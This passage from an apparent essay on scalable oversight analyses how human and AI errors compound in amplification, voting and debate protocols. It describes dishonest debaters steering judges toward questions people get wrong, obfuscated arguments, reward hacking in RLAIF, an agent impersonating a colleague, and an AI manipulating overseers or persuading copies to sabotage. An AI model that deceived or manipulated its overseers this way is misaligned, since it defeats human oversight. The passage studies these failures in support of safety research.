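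Few human error rates are low enough. When two typists enter the same form and resolve their differences, they still get about 0.14 percent of the fields wrong. At that rate, the chance of getting all 1,024 answers right would be only 24 percent. People can also make mistakes when they split questions and combine answers. The full tree contains 3,070 splits, answers and combinations, so at an error rate of 0.1 percent, the chance of no mistakes is under 5 percent.

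The formula assumes that mistakes on different questions are independent. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theory of how to combine unreliable problem-solvers, also gives limits that hold without this assumption. The chance of at least one mistake is at most n × e and at least the error rate on the hardest question. For 1,024 questions with an error rate of 0.01 percent each, the chance is between 0.01 and 10.24 percent.

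Clustered mistakes do less damage than scattered ones. Suppose an overseer completes one tree a day and answers perfectly, except on one day in a thousand, when she is ill and gets everything wrong. Her error rate is 0.1 percent, and 99.9 percent of her trees contain no mistakes.

### When a wrong answer does no harm

Many conclusions can be right despite some wrong answers. Suppose people misjudge 1 percent of the numbers between 1 and 1,024 when counting primes. They will wrongly count eight or nine of the 852 non-primes and miss one or two of the 172 primes, so their total will be around 179. The total will be exactly right only about 1 percent of the time, when the two kinds of mistake cancel out. But if the question is whether there are more than 150 primes, they will almost certainly get it right.

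Recombining sub-answers can also correct errors. If a conclusion is based on the majority of three sub-answers, one wrong sub-answer doesn't change it. If each sub-answer has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, at least two of the three will be wrong only 0.03 percent of the time.

Errors can matter less in training too. If an overseer misjudges a random 1 percent of an AI's actions, the average reward for each kind of action barely changes, so the AI still learns to avoid what she usually marks as bad.

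An inconsistency can also expose a mistake. Suppose two teams count the primes separately and get 172 and 173. They can find the number they disagree about in ten rounds by comparing their counts half by half, as in the debate about primes. This requires twice as many answers as a single count, plus a few comparisons. It fails if both teams make the same mistake, because then their totals agree.

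Somebody also has to act on the inconsistency. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs in which several AI agents worked together. In 72 percent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. In another run they describe, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for information. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

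These figures probably make agents look worse than they are, because runs in which an agent noticed and fixed an error may have succeeded and so stayed out of the sample. An AI model also did the classifying. But the study does show that an error can go uncorrected even when a contradiction is plainly visible.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a dependable computer from parts that sometimes fail. One of his examples is a memory cell that stores a bit by repeating it in every cycle. If the cell makes a mistake in 1 percent of cycles, the chance that it still holds the right bit falls to about 57 percent after 100 cycles and eventually approaches 50 percent, which is no better than guessing.

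His remedy was to run three copies of a machine and take the majority result. The part that takes the majority can fail too. If each copy is wrong with probability η, and the majority part fails with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If ε is below 1/6, repeating this procedure brings the error rate to a stable level somewhat above ε. For example, if the majority part fails 8 percent of the time, the error rate settles at nearly 11 percent. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error rate approaches 50 percent.

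Von Neumann's rigorous argument for any network required parts that fail less than 0.73 percent of the time, and the number of parts roughly tripled with each extra layer of operations. At 160 layers, the machine would need more parts than there are electrons in the universe. He therefore proposed a method that needs fewer parts. A bundle of wires carries each signal, and special parts restore agreement within the bundle after each operation. With parts that fail 0.5 percent of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3 percent of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 in fewer than one in a billion.

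Von Neumann also pointed out that a network ending in a single part can't be more reliable than that part. Similarly, if one person alone does the final recombination, checking lower in the tree can't make the result more reliable than she is.

He called it unrealistic to assume, as he had, that every part always fails at the same rate. He also warned that a machine whose output feeds back into its input may store a mistake and keep repeating it. Amplification also feeds output back into input.

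### Reliability amplification

Paul Christiano proposed a similar repair for amplification in 2016. If an overseer combines ten answers from an AI that is wrong 1 percent of the time, and any wrong answer spoils the result, the result is wrong almost 10 percent of the time. The next AI learns to imitate these less reliable results, and after a few more rounds the newest AI is nearly always wrong.

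Christiano therefore wanted to alternate amplification with a step he called reliability amplification. Three copies of the AI discuss a question, each proposes an answer, and all three vote for the proposals they approve of. If good copies can recognise each other's good proposals, the outcome is bad only when at least two copies are bad.

Voting can offset the errors that amplification adds only if the initial error rate is low enough. Suppose each round of amplification multiplies the error rate by ten and is followed by a majority vote of three. An error rate of 0.1 percent rises to 1 percent, and the vote cuts it to 0.03 percent. In the next round it rises to 0.3 percent and falls to 0.003 percent. But an error rate of 1 percent rises to 10 percent, and the vote only cuts it to 2.8 percent, which is higher than where it started. In this example, the error rate shrinks from round to round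 only if it starts below about a third of a percent.

Voting is simple when a question has one right answer, but an overseer's question may have many good ones. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random. If the copies can't agree on which good answer to support, voting doesn't make the bad answer less likely to be chosen. Splitting a task has this problem, since two sensible people will rarely write the same list of sub-questions.

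In a long task, a good first move may also depend on a plan that only one copy has worked out. If the others vote for the move, they then rely on that copy to carry out the plan, so the copies have to agree on the plan as well as the move. Christiano also assumed that the three copies have similar abilities. If a bad copy is much more capable than the two good ones, it may persuade them to do something whose danger they can't see.

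### Asking until one answer leads

When a question has one right answer, an efficient method is to keep asking it until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses this method, and its analysis cautiously assumes that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer.

Let p be the chance that a single vote is right. If the right answer wins after j wrong votes, it has j + k votes, and any particular sequence like this has probability p<sup>j+k</sup>(1 − p)<sup>j</sup>. Swap every right vote in the sequence for a wrong one and the wrong answer wins instead, with probability p<sup>j</sup>(1 − p)<sup>j+k</sup>. The first probability divided by the second is (p/(1 − p))<sup>k</sup>, whatever j is. These are therefore the odds that the right answer wins, and its probability of winning is

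1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>).

If people are 99 percent accurate, the odds that a single answer is right are 99 to 1. The odds rise to 9,801 to 1 for an answer that leads by two votes, and to 970,299 to 1 for one that leads by three. The table shows the chance that all 1,024 answers are right.

| Accuracy on each question | One answer | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
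| 99.9% | 36% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 0.003% | 90% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | almost 0 | under 0.001% | 25% | 98% |
| 80% | almost 0 | almost 0 | under 0.001% | 37% |

This takes few answers per question when people are accurate, because they usually agree at once. At 99 percent accuracy, a lead of two takes about 2,090 answers for the whole tree, and a lead of three about 3,130. It takes many more when accuracy is close to 50 percent. At 60 percent, people would need a lead of 23 to have a 90 percent chance of getting the whole tree right, and each question would take 115 answers on average.

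Longer tasks need only slightly larger leads. If each vote is 99 percent accurate, each extra vote in the lead multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 99, so a task can have about 99 times as many steps and still be as likely to succeed. The required lead, k, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Meyerson and colleagues also argue mathematically for very small pieces. If each vote covers 1,000 steps at 99 percent accuracy per step, two voters will rarely produce the same correct sequence, and by their formula the task costs about 23,000 times as much as when each vote covers a single step. This supports the case for splitting, because although more pieces mean more chances to go wrong, voting is much cheaper on small pieces.

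### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never go on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, included a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the new position. With a lead of three, the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

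The model's error rate was on the order of one in 1,000. If it was exactly that on every step, using a single answer per move would have had no realistic chance of solving the puzzle. Requiring a lead of two would have solved it 35 percent of the time, and requiring a lead of three would have solved it 99.9 percent of the time.

But the errors weren't entirely random. Meyerson and colleagues threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often came from confused reasoning. When they repaired such answers instead, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than chance would explain.

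One step took 18 votes. The model received each peg as a list of disks from bottom to top. In both wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for this step, the model mistook disk 14, the first on the list, for the top disk, which was disk 2. The two answers chose the same illegal move but recorded different positions after it, so they counted as separate candidates. If the positions had matched, the right answer would have had a stronger competing candidate.

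The puzzle also suits the method unusually well, because a short program can solve it, every move has one right answer, and the model didn't have to work out a strategy. In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had copies of the model split up multiplication problems, vote on which split to use, and vote again on how to combine the results. With enough votes, the copies solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers. So voting can sometimes correct mistakes in the splitting too, at least in arithmetic, where a good split is easy to recognise.

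### Questions that most judges get wrong

Voting amplifies whatever most judges think. If only 40 percent of judges get a question right, requiring a lead of three votes produces the right answer 23 percent of the time, and requiring a lead of ten does so less than 2 percent of the time.

You can't tell from average accuracy whether voting will help. Suppose two groups of judges are both 99 percent accurate. In the first, each judge errs at random on one question in 100. In the second, all the judges get the same one question in 100 wrong. If one judge answers each question, both groups get a whole tree right about 0.003 percent of the time. Collecting votes until one answer leads by three raises this to 99.9 percent for the first group but doesn't help the second.

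Now suppose that only one question in 1,000 is one that most judges get wrong. A tree of 1,024 questions has a 36 percent chance of containing no such question, so voting can't raise the chance of a correct tree above 36 percent, even if it removes every random error.

Voting can even lower the chance that the whole tree is right. Suppose 60 percent of judges are wrong on these bad questions and nobody is ever wrong on the rest. With single answers, the tree is entirely right 54 percent of the time, because a single judge sometimes gets a bad question right. With unlimited voting, the wrong answer always wins on a bad question, and the figure drops to 36 percent.

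Aksu states the general rule that as the number of voters grows, the error rate of the majority approaches the chance that some shared cause has made most of them wrong. Christiano's scheme deals with an AI that occasionally fails, and he doesn't claim that it solves the problem of shared errors. He left it to security amplification to handle questions on which nearly every copy fails.

### Errors that gather on a few steps

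In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found this limit in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle that looks no harder than the Towers of Hanoi. The player has to swap n red and n blue pieces, which start at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them, by sliding and jumping. The researchers gave o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, a strategy and the current position, and asked for the next move and the new position.

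| Puzzle size (n) | Moves | One answer per move | Voting with a lead of 3 | Looking ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 143 | 14% solved | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Voting stopped working on these puzzles even though each has fewer than 200 moves. In the Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8 percent on every step the researchers tested. In Checkers Jumping, it was near zero on most steps but above 50 percent on a few steps in puzzles of size 12 and up. If the model gets a step wrong 60 percent of the time, voting until one answer is three votes ahead picks the right answer only 23 percent of the time, so one such step keeps the success rate for the whole puzzle below a quarter.

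The model usually chose the right move and then miscopied the board. When another red piece joined a long row of red pieces, it often left one out. That step is short, local and checkable, and it is easy for a person who counts carefully, but this model mostly failed it. (In the Towers of Hanoi each disk has its own number, which probably makes the position easier to copy.)

Rephrasing the question worked better than repeating it. In Pushkin and Abbé's method, the model answers each step several times, and the system accepts the answer if all the attempts agree. Otherwise, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. The system discards any sequence that conflicts with moves it has already accepted, then takes a vote on the next move.

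A step that is hard from one starting point can be easy from another. GPT-5.2, a larger OpenAI model, got its hardest step in the size-15 puzzle right half the time when it started there, 74 percent of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. Combining starting points mattered most. Without it, o4-mini solved the size-12 puzzle 4 percent of the time and never solved the size-13 puzzle.

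Looking ahead used four to five times as much text as voting and restored some of the context that splitting had removed. It also depends on disagreement among answers to reveal which steps are hard. At size 17, GPT-5.2 often gave the same wrong answer 17 times in a row, and the researchers had to draw 70 answers to each step to see a disagreement reliably.

### How much judges' errors overlap

Different models made mistakes on largely different steps of Checkers Jumping, so a mixed group of judges might do better than copies of one model. Li and Hai (2026) tested this in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, using 28 language models that approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite a common misconception.

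Asking the same model again hardly helped. The median correlation between its errors on repeated attempts was 1.00, as high as it can be, and a majority of three barely improved the results. For models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6. (The correlations refer to an underlying score that, in their statistical model, determines each vote.)

Li and Hai give a formula for the error that remains however many judges vote. With a correlation of 0.6 between judges who are each right 80 percent of the time, voting can at best cut the error rate from 20 percent to about 14 percent. If the formula also holds for judges who are right 99 percent of the time, the remaining error rate is 0.13 percent, and all 1,024 answers in a tree would be right about 25 percent of the time. If the judges' errors were independent, voting until one answer was three votes ahead would raise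 that to 99.9 percent.

This seems to conflict with the million-move result. When Meyerson and colleagues ran their model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, it got no step wrong both times. The difference is probably due to the kind of task. A model that misplaces a disk by accident will probably place it correctly next time, but it will repeat a common misconception it has learned. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) found similar stability when models predicted people's votes. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for over 99 percent of voters, so the extra runs couldn't correct its mistakes about them. An overseer's job of deciding whether a step is acceptable is more like Li and Hai's tasks than like moving disks.

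### From models to people

Both puzzle experiments used AI models. The arithmetic of voting is the same for people, but a person remembers her earlier answer, so repeating a question usually means asking more people, whereas a developer can ask a fresh copy of a model. If people answered with 99 percent accuracy and took a minute per answer, requiring a three-vote lead at each step of a million-step task would take over 53,000 hours of human work. Debate avoids most of this work because people never see most of the questions.

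The limited evidence suggests that different people's errors overlap a good deal, though they should overlap less than the errors of copies of a model, since people differ more from one another. If two typists who each get 0.29 percent of fields wrong made their mistakes independently, both would mistype the same field less than once in 100,000 fields. The actual error rate after double entry is 0.14 percent, more than a hundred times higher, although the two rates come from different sets of studies. Some of the remaining errors must come from resolving a difference between the two entries the wrong way. Others could come from illegible handwriting, which can mislead both typists in the same way.

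Errors on the supposedly trivial questions in *Humanity's First Exam* also seem to be concentrated on certain questions. Four people answered each of the 315 questions, and the published counts imply that at least three of the four were wrong on between 14 and 28 of them. If every question had been equally hard and the errors independent, we would expect about eight such questions. Four people are too few to show what most people would say, but on some of these questions, asking more people would probably have increased confidence in a wrong answer.

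Splitting a task can itself cause judges to make the same mistake, because they all lack whatever necessary context a leaf question leaves out. In Ought's film-review experiment, for instance, more judges might not have helped, since they would have read the same quotations and could have overlooked the same missing evidence.

With human judges, the equivalent of looking ahead would be to give some of them more of the surrounding material, or to have another group split the task differently. Either could expose a mistake that every judge makes when seeing only the small piece. But judges who see more of the task are answering larger questions, so they lose some of the protection against manipulation that small questions may provide.

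It would also be hard to show that such mistakes are rare enough. A tree of 1,024 questions has a 90 percent chance of containing none that most judges get wrong only if no more than about one question in 10,000 is of that kind. To show this with 95 percent confidence, a developer would need to give several judges about 30,000 test questions with known answers, and the majority would have to be right on every one. The test questions would also have to resemble the real ones, including any that an AI had chosen because people tend to get them wrong.

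## Checking one step chosen by an opponent

Debate largely keeps small errors from compounding, because a person checks only the step in dispute. The result is only as reliable as people's judgment of the step the debaters choose. The honest debater must also be able to find the faulty step.

### Cross-examination

*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of research at OpenAI in late 2019, introduced cross-examination, which stops debaters from exploiting ambiguity. Suppose Alice says that there are 97 primes from 1 to 509 and 76 from 509 to 1,024, without saying which range includes 509. Whichever count Bob disputes, she can make it right by replying that its range includes 509. Under cross-examination, Bob questions a copy of Alice that the developers saved when she made the claim, before he chose which count to dispute, so the copy can't fit its answer to his choice.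 If it puts 509 in only one range, the count for the other is wrong, and if it puts 509 in both, Bob can quote the contradiction to the judge.

In later theoretical work, the term usually refers to a simpler procedure:

1. Alice writes out every step of her work, including the intermediate results.
2. Bob accepts the work or points to one step that doesn't follow from the steps it relies on.
3. The judge checks that step. Bob wins if it is wrong, and otherwise Alice wins.

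To count the primes, Alice records whether each of 1,024 numbers is prime and writes down 1,023 sums, for 2,047 lines in all. If her total is wrong, at least one line must be wrong, because correct lines would give the correct total. Bob names a wrong line, and the judge checks it by testing one number or adding two counts. When the debaters instead halve the range round by round, the judge checks ten sums and one number, so cross-examination cuts her work from eleven checks to one.

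Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much the judge has to read. They model Alice's work as a circuit of logic gates, each of which turns two bits (zeros or ones) into one. The judge reads the number of the gate that Bob disputes, which takes log<sub>2</sub>(size) bits, where size is the number of gates. She then reads three more bits, the gate's output and its two inputs. The total is log<sub>2</sub>(size) + 3 bits, or 13 for 1,024 gates, 23 for a million and 43 for a trillion. The judge can't read much less than this. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, she has to read at least 20 bits.

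Most of those bits only specify where the judge should look. She makes a single judgment, whether one output follows from two inputs, and the proof assumes she never gets it wrong. It also allows the debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the result changes when debaters have limited power or when the judge has to consult human values.

Writing out every step can also take a lot of work. In the doubly-efficient debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed earlier, the number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is, even if people's answers vary at random. A person checking an AI-written contract would read the same small number of sentences for a thousand pages as for ten. But the AI has to write an argument so detailed that people could in principle check all of it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that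 such an argument can be far too long to write, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The debaters then have to split the argument and write out only the parts they dispute.

### What a single check does to human error

Suppose a judge errs at random on 1 percent of checks. (The calculations here are illustrations, not results from the debate papers.) People who answered all 1,024 leaf questions would almost never get every one right. A judge who makes eleven checks gets them all right in about 90 percent of debates, and a judge who makes one check is right in 99 percent, whatever the size of the tree. Several people can also check the same step with little extra work. Asking until one answer is three votes ahead takes about three people, and the result would be wrong about once in a million debates.

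These figures don't hold if a dishonest debater knows which questions people get wrong. Suppose Alice wants to claim that there are 173 primes. She lists 943 as prime and does everything else correctly, so Bob has only one wrong line to dispute. 943 is 23 × 41, but a judge who only tries dividing by the primes up to 13 will side with Alice. Alice can choose from 852 non-primes in the range, and she needs only one that fools the judge.

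If most people get the same 0.1 percent of questions wrong, and those questions are scattered at random, a tree of 1,024 questions has a 64 percent chance of containing at least one of them. A judge who checked one random question per debate would find one in only one debate in a thousand, but a dishonest debater can steer the judge to one whenever the tree contains it. Asking more people doesn't help, because most of them would get the same question wrong.

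The risk is greater if the debater can choose how to split the task. If 0.1 percent of questions are ones that most people get wrong, and she has ten possible splits, each containing different questions, the chance that at least one split contains such a question is over 99.9 percent. But that question helps her only if the mistake favours her side and affects the conclusion.

The honest debater can also reply. In the version Irving and colleagues first described, a debate ends when one side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. Bob can therefore point out that 23 × 41 = 943, which the judge can confirm by multiplying. The relevant error rate is therefore how often people are still wrong after both sides have given their best explanations. It could be much lower than the error rate without help, but it could also be higher, because the dishonest debater gets to explain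 too.

An AI can exploit questions that people get wrong even if the developers don't know which questions those are. Training rewards whichever debater wins, so it reinforces any habit of steering debates towards those questions.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In all these examples Bob knows which step is wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that debaters often lacked this knowledge in practice debates about physics problems. A dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument, one that both sides knew was flawed although neither could find the flaw.

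One way to build such an argument uses only simple logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend the false claim that a bridge is safe. She looks for a statement that neither debater can settle, such as that its steel came from a certain mill. She then makes two sub-claims:

- The steel came from that mill.
- If the steel came from that mill, the bridge is safe.

If the steel did come from the mill, the second sub-claim is false, because the bridge is unsafe. If it didn't, only the first is false, because in logic an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Bob knows that exactly one sub-claim is false but can only guess which.

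Alice can split each sub-claim in the same way, using a new statement that nobody can settle. After ten rounds she has 1,024 leaf claims, exactly one of which is false, and Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking it. Even a judge who never makes a mistake would side with Alice in 1,023 of 1,024 debates, because the disputed claim would be true. After twenty rounds, Bob's chance of picking the false claim is about one in a million.

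Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number known to be the product of two primes, though nobody has found them. Alice denies that it has any factors. She picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob can prove that one of these claims is false, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. But if he could always say which claim was false, he could find a factor by narrowing the range over about a thousand rounds.

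They don't expect this particular trick to work, because Bob could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. The judge would then give little weight to his failure to find the flaw. The physics arguments were harder to discredit. An expert may suspect an argument because she has solved many similar problems and this approach feels wrong, but she can't easily turn that feeling into steps a layperson can check.

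The judge can't reject every long argument whose critic says "there must be a mistake somewhere", because a dishonest critic can say the same about a correct one. Barnes and Christiano compared the physics trees with honest arguments and found that honest arguments could also be long and need many steps to all be right. Two honest trees, each less than half written out, already contained about 30 statements. The largest disagreement about any leaf was between near certainty and 96 percent. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to favour the honest side, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

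They concluded that people can trust an argument only if checking steps at random would probably reveal a flaw. The argument has to be either short or robust enough that only many flaws together could make its conclusion wrong. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments. The same problem affects amplification, where a tree may contain questions that the AI doesn't know how to answer.

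### Making the debater who splits find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part she thinks he has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She splits that part in turn, and this continues until a person judges a leaf. Alice earns points in proportion to the size of Bob's errors, but only if she gets their direction right.

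Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says the overall claim is false and each part has a 90 percent chance of being true. These statements are consistent because he thinks exactly one part is false. The part Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by 10 percentage points. If she splits that part into ten more, he gives each a 99 percent chance of being true and is probably off by only 1 point. His errors shrink each round, so Alice gains very little by hiding the flaw.

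But a dishonest Bob can use the same numbers against an honest Alice. If all ten parts are true, he can still reject her claim while misjudging each part by only 10 percentage points. The protocol therefore works for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a factor, ρ. If each part has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ percent chance of being wrong. For a conclusion that needs all ten parts to be true, ρ is 10.

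If Alice has a stable argument and knows the answer to every part, she can win against any Bob. A Bob who lies about the original claim must eventually contradict either his own earlier estimates or the person who judges the leaf. The points available grow each round, so what Alice gains by catching him outweighs what she lost earlier. An honest Bob can hold a dishonest Alice to a low score even if her argument is unstable. (The first version of the main theorem contained an error in how it defined stability, which a later version corrected.)

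These guarantees have several limits. Honest debaters lose some correct arguments because those arguments aren't stable. Bob wins only on average over many questions, so a particular answer may still be wrong. The bound on the computing power he needs grows more than eightfold with each extra part in a split, so Alice can use only a few parts at a time. Bob also needs access to the same methods of reasoning as Alice. Irving said in a comment that if Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

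The one published attempt to train AI systems this way had little success. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used small language models (one to eight billion parameters) on questions about long passages. In the main experiment, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent. The prover's average reward was usually negative, and it often produced sub-claims that had little to do with the original claim. Guan and Hou say that these results don't refute the theory, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind's alignment team, reports better results for debate on mathematics problems with an AI judge. When the team trained a single model on the judge's scores, the scores kept rising even after the model's accuracy peaked and began to fall, and debate reduced this problem.

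### Rejecting arguments that one mistake could overturn

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler procedure that handles the same class of arguments. Alice splits her claim into parts and answers every part. Bob then either shows that it would take too few wrong answers to overturn her conclusion, in which case she loses at once, or picks a part at random for the next round. The rounds end at a single leaf question, which a person answers, and Alice loses if her answer differs from that person's. Bob has to understand how the conclusion depends on the parts, but he doesn't need to know which part is false.

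In the main example, people will accept a claim if most of the papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them qualify. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of catching one that doesn't qualify. If Alice says that only 50 papers qualify, she may be wrong about just one, and his chance may be as low as 1 in 50.

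Li and colleagues express this as a factor: 1 divided by the best chance Bob can guarantee himself by choosing how often to pick each part. The factor is 4 for the two-thirds majority, 50 for the narrow one, and 99 for a conclusion that needs all 99 papers. If the debaters agree on a limit of 4, Alice automatically loses with 50 papers out of 99, even if she is right about every one of them. She then has to find a more robust argument or give up the claim.

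When Alice splits each part again in the same way, Bob needs to pick a false part in every round. With a factor of 4 and d layers, his chance of doing so is at least 1 in 4<sup>d</sup>. Checking the whole tree would require answering 99<sup>d</sup> questions.

| Layers | Debates needed with a factor of 4 | Debates needed with a factor of 50 | Leaf questions in the whole tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
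| 1 | 4 | 50 | 99 |
| 2 | 16 | 2,500 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 64 | 125,000 | 970,299 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 312,500,000 | 9,509,900,499 |

The table shows the average number of debates needed to catch a false claim in the worst case for Bob. With three layers and a factor of 4, a 95 percent chance of catching it requires about 190 debates, far fewer than the 970,299 questions.

But repeating the debate also lets human errors compound again. An honest Alice must win all 190 debates, and the judge could wrongly reject her correct answer in any of them. If people err at random on 1 percent of leaf questions, she wins every debate only about 15 percent of the time. Asking several people each question until one answer is three votes ahead fixes this, but it requires about 580 human answers instead of 190.

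The rule against fragile arguments also gives some protection when most people make the same mistake. With a narrow majority, a dishonest Alice needs only one false paper that people wrongly accept. With a two-thirds majority, she needs at least 17, because Bob might pick any of them. If such mistakes are rare and randomly scattered, she has almost no chance of finding 17 among 99 papers. But the mistakes may share a cause. If all 17 papers rely on the same mistaken theory and the judges believe it, that one false belief is enough to make them accept all 17.

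For some arguments the procedure saves nothing. When two counts must add up to an exact number of primes, both must be right, so the factor is 2. Ten layers then give 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, which is the number of leaves in the tree. Mathematical proofs have the same problem, because one false step can invalidate a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical claims and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

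Li and colleagues also prove that no other set of rules can do much better on the same tree, as long as the leaf questions are all different and debaters learn about human judgment only by asking. If every split in a tree with d layers has a factor of at least ρ, then finding the right answer at least 95 percent of the time takes at least 0.9 × ρ<sup>d</sup> questions. With three layers, that is 58 questions for a factor of 4 and about 873,000 for a factor of 99.

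This lower bound is compatible with the result that a judge can check a million gates by reading 23 bits, because it counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's, including any he answers himself by predicting what a person would say. In cross-examination, Bob can go through all of Alice's work and then show the judge a single line. The lower bound applies to the work of finding that line. Li and colleagues say that a better method would need to use more information about how human judgment works than people's answers reveal, and they doubt that anyone can read human judgment like computer code.

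### Allowing for some wrong human answers

A debate is supposed to reach the conclusion that people would reach if they worked through the whole tree. If people are systematically wrong about the leaves, working through the tree may lead them to a false conclusion, and a perfect debate would reach the same one. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) asked what a debate could still achieve if people were wrong on a small fraction of questions and nobody knew which ones.

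In his proposal, Bob chooses a rule that picks out up to a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the debate reaches one of these, he can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every set of changes Bob is allowed to make. If people are wrong on no more than a fraction ε of questions, their real mistakes are one such set, so those mistakes can't make a false argument succeed.

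Bob also has to apply his rule consistently. Irving suggests saving a copy of him, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. For each question, the judge asks Cliff whether to reject the human answer, then resets him so that he can't adapt to anything that happens during the debate. The judge also tests Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't reject too often. Irving notes one weakness, which is that Cliff may have to work out a great deal in advance. It is also unclear what the method guarantees when the debaters' computing power is limited.

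The fraction of questions people get wrong depends on which questions are counted. Irving distinguishes the questions people ordinarily receive from those they receive once debaters have learned to play well. The two can be very different, because the debaters may concentrate on strange questions that otherwise almost never come up. Suppose people get one in 1,000 ordinary questions wrong, but trained debaters steer half of their debates towards the ones people get wrong. People would then be wrong in half of all debates, even though a test on ordinary questions had correctly put their error rate at 0.1 percent.

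Developers can record the questions people receive from trained debaters and measure people's errors on those instead. This test is more relevant, but further training may change the questions.

Wei Dai objected that nobody can measure ε for many of the questions that matter, because there are no known correct answers to compare with people's answers. Irving replied that for some questions, developers can get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as giving a team of experts more time, and can use these answers to estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong. For other questions, they can raise ε until debate stops making progress on the task, then lower it a little. He admitted that the second option "isn't amazing".

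I think the first reply helps where more care corrects mistakes, but it can't reveal a mistake that the experts share. The second gives developers as much protection as is practical, which may be less than they need. If people are wrong on 1 percent of the relevant questions and debate stops being useful when ε exceeds 0.1 percent, this method sets ε ten times too low, and nothing in the procedure reveals the error.

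Dai also asked whether Bob chooses his rule after seeing the question under debate. If so, Bob could use all his rejections on the few answers that matter to that question. In Irving's procedure, the question comes first and the judge then saves the copy of Bob. Suppose there are a million possible questions and ε is 0.1 percent. Bob can reject 1,000 answers, which is nearly every leaf in a tree with 1,024 leaves, so he could defeat almost any true argument. If ε is a fraction of the leaves in that one tree, Bob can reject only one answer, which still defeats any argument that needs every leaf to be right. Irving's reply addressed only how to set ε.

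In another comment on the proposal, Roger Dearnaley argued that a single fraction is too simple to describe human error. The chance of a mistake depends on the person's skill and on whether she is tired, rushed or under stress. Some of these conditions make her more random, but manipulation can push her answers in a direction the manipulator chooses.

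## Short inputs as a defence against manipulation

Christiano expects any overseer to judge surprisingly badly on many inputs, because of trickery, a threat, a bug in the software that displays the question, or some oddity that nobody foresaw. An AI trained hard to win the overseer's approval will probably find some of these inputs, and an AI that imitates the overseer will judge badly on the same ones.

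Voting among copies of Christiano doesn't prevent manipulation, because the copies share the same weaknesses. If an argument persuades one copy to sabotage the group's work, it will also persuade the other copies that see it.

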